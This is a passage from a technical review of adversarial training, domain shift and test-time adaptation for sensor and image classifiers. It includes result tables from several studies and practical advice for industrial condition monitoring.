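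Adversarial training helped with small changes between neighbouring video frames, which are closer to what it trains for. In two collections of videos, effective robustness averaged 6.7 and 4.9 points. But relative robustness was negative on average in both, at −8.5 and −0.7 points for 50-layer ResNets, because the defended networks started from a lower accuracy. The main exception was a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, where one adversarially trained network with an added denoising step gained 5.7 points over its undefended version.

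Taori and colleagues found that training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that improved effective robustness across several natural shifts. The gains were small, and some networks trained on far more data showed none.

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, tested whether protection against attacks survives a change of domain. They trained 50-layer ResNets on several kinds of images and tested them on a kind absent from training. The adversarial training in the table weights original and PGD-perturbed images equally. The attack is AutoAttack with a budget of 2/255 of the pixel range. The first two columns of results show the percentage accuracy on unaltered images, and the last two show the percentage of attacks that succeed after adversarial training, calculated from the reported accuracies.

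| Dataset | New domain, ordinary training | New domain, adversarial training | Attack success, known domains | Attack success, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photos, art, cartoons, sketches) | 80 | 75 | 18 | 25 |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 59 | 52 | 27 | 35 |
| VLCS (four photo collections) | 75 | 69 | 26 | 32 |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 44 | 28 | 26 | 86 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue from several hospitals) | 94 | 91 | 13 | 33 |

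Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy in the new domain on all five datasets. Its protection against attacks carried over to the new domain, but to widely varying degrees. On PACS, the attack succeeded only slightly more often in the new domain than in the known ones. On the wildlife photographs, its success rate rose from 26% to 86%, so a robustness test at the original camera locations would have greatly overstated the protection at new ones.

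A network that was more robust in the known domains was usually more robust in the new one too. Alhamoud and colleagues also used randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and guarantees that changes up to a certain size can't alter the combined answer. On PACS, that size was on average only about 6% smaller in new domains, but the drop at a new hospital was about four times as large. Visual similarity between domains didn't predict how much protection would carry over. For example, photographs were the PACS domain least like the others by two measures of similarity, yet guarantees carried over to them best.

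### Does adapting to new conditions protect against attacks?

The reverse approach starts with a method for distribution shift and tests whether it also resists attacks. In a factory, adaptation usually has to work without examples of faults in the new conditions, but healthy data are much easier to get because a newly installed or recently serviced machine normally starts out healthy. *Practical Test-Time Domain Adaptation for Industrial Condition Monitoring by Leveraging Normal-Class Data* (2025) uses these healthy data to adapt a trained model while it is in use. The method can detect a shift by comparing the predictions of several models with different settings. If the predictions differ more than usual, the data have probably changed.

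Recordings from healthy machines show how the background has changed but not how a fault will look. Suppose a healthy machine has a vibration strength of 1.0, a damaged one has 2.0, and an alarm sounds above 1.5. If both strengths double at a higher speed, healthy machines set off the alarm. Dividing by the healthy level at the new speed restores the values to 1.0 and 2.0. But if the damaged machine's strength is only 2.6 at the new speed, the corrected value is 1.3 and the alarm doesn't sound.

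The study used five of the industrial datasets that Goodarzi and colleagues had tested, and added bearings from Saarland University mounted in different positions. Each dataset had two new test conditions. The area under the ROC curve averaged above 99%, which means that faulty windows almost always received higher scores than healthy ones, and there were few false alarms. This very good result isn't directly comparable with Goodarzi and colleagues' accuracy figures, which are for naming several classes. According to the study, a model may cope with different speeds within a limited range and still be hard to adapt to another type of bearing.

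These tests measure performance under a shift, not under attack. Chen and colleagues did attack adapted sensor models, though this wasn't the main purpose of their study. They attacked ordinary networks with and without alignment, which adapts EEG recordings to a new session without using labels. The table shows results for two of their datasets. In the first, people imagined six kinds of movement, and in the second, the networks had to recognise the brain's response to a target. "Attacked" again means AutoAttack with ε = 0.03, and all figures are balanced accuracy in per cent, which counts each class equally.

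| Task and network | Unaltered, not aligned | Unaltered, aligned | Attacked, not aligned | Attacked, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six movements, EEGNet | 29.5 | 32.7 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| Six movements, DeepCNN | 22.0 | 25.1 | 7.2 | 0.6 |
| Six movements, ShallowCNN | 35.7 | 46.5 | 7.1 | 3.7 |
| Target response, EEGNet | 85.0 | 84.4 | 56.4 | 74.5 |
| Target response, DeepCNN | 83.6 | 82.4 | 54.3 | 70.5 |
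| Target response, ShallowCNN | 84.5 | 82.5 | 55.4 | 73.6 |

On the six-movement task, alignment made every network more accurate on later recordings but easier to attack, while on the target-response task it did the opposite. Across all five datasets and three networks, alignment raised accuracy under this attack in eight cases and lowered it in seven. The improvement in ordinary accuracy therefore didn't predict the effect on accuracy under attack.

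A weakness of this comparison is that the attacks changed the signal after alignment, so the same ε can correspond to different changes at the electrodes. Some of the apparent gains and losses may come from this difference. A stricter test would perturb the raw signal and include alignment in the attack, as Fink and colleagues did with normalisation at CERN.

Adaptation may also create an opening for attackers, because the model updates itself from incoming data. If an attacker can alter the recordings that the software treats as healthy, the model may learn a false baseline for the machine. The operator should therefore confirm that the machine is healthy and protect those recordings from tampering before using them.

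### What to choose

Adversarial training isn't designed for changes in machine speed, because a change from 1,500 to 900 rpm alters the signal far more than a typical attack budget allows. If the machine runs over a known range of speeds, the first step is to collect training data across that range and give the network windows that cover equal numbers of shaft turns. The engineer should hold out whole speeds to check that the network works between the speeds it was trained on, and hold out whole bearings to check that it hasn't memorised individual bearings. If some error remains, recordings of the healthy machine at the new speed can help adapt the network.

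If sensor faults are the main concern, the training data should reflect the faults recorded in the maintenance log. For noisy readings, random perturbations are a sensible first choice because they take less computation to generate than PGD perturbations and did about as well in SensorFault-Bench, a forecasting benchmark. Gaps and stuck readings should be simulated in training, since small changes to each value don't imitate them. The final test should use recorded faults from the same equipment. These methods should also be compared on the classifier itself, because the SensorFault-Bench ranking comes from forecasting.

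Adversarial training makes most sense when someone could realistically alter the sensor readings and would gain from doing so. Training should use a multi-step attack and a range of perturbation budgets based on what the attacker could change at the sensor. If the data come from several sessions or machines, aligning them first is worthwhile. Tests should combine several attacks and repeat them in each operating condition, because protection can shrink when conditions change.

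The Tennessee Eastman results give a rough idea of when adversarial training is worth the accuracy it loses on unaltered data. If an attacker alters a share p of the windows using the most damaging of the six attacks at ε = 0.30, the average accuracy is 90 − 71p per cent for the ordinary TCN and 77 − 5p per cent for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained TCN is therefore more accurate only if p exceeds about 20%, or about 30% at ε = 0.03. Few plants would expect attacks that often, but these averages weight all errors equally. An attacker can wait for the one window in which a missed fault would do serious damage, and an operator who fears that may reasonably accept 13 more errors in every 100 unaltered windows.
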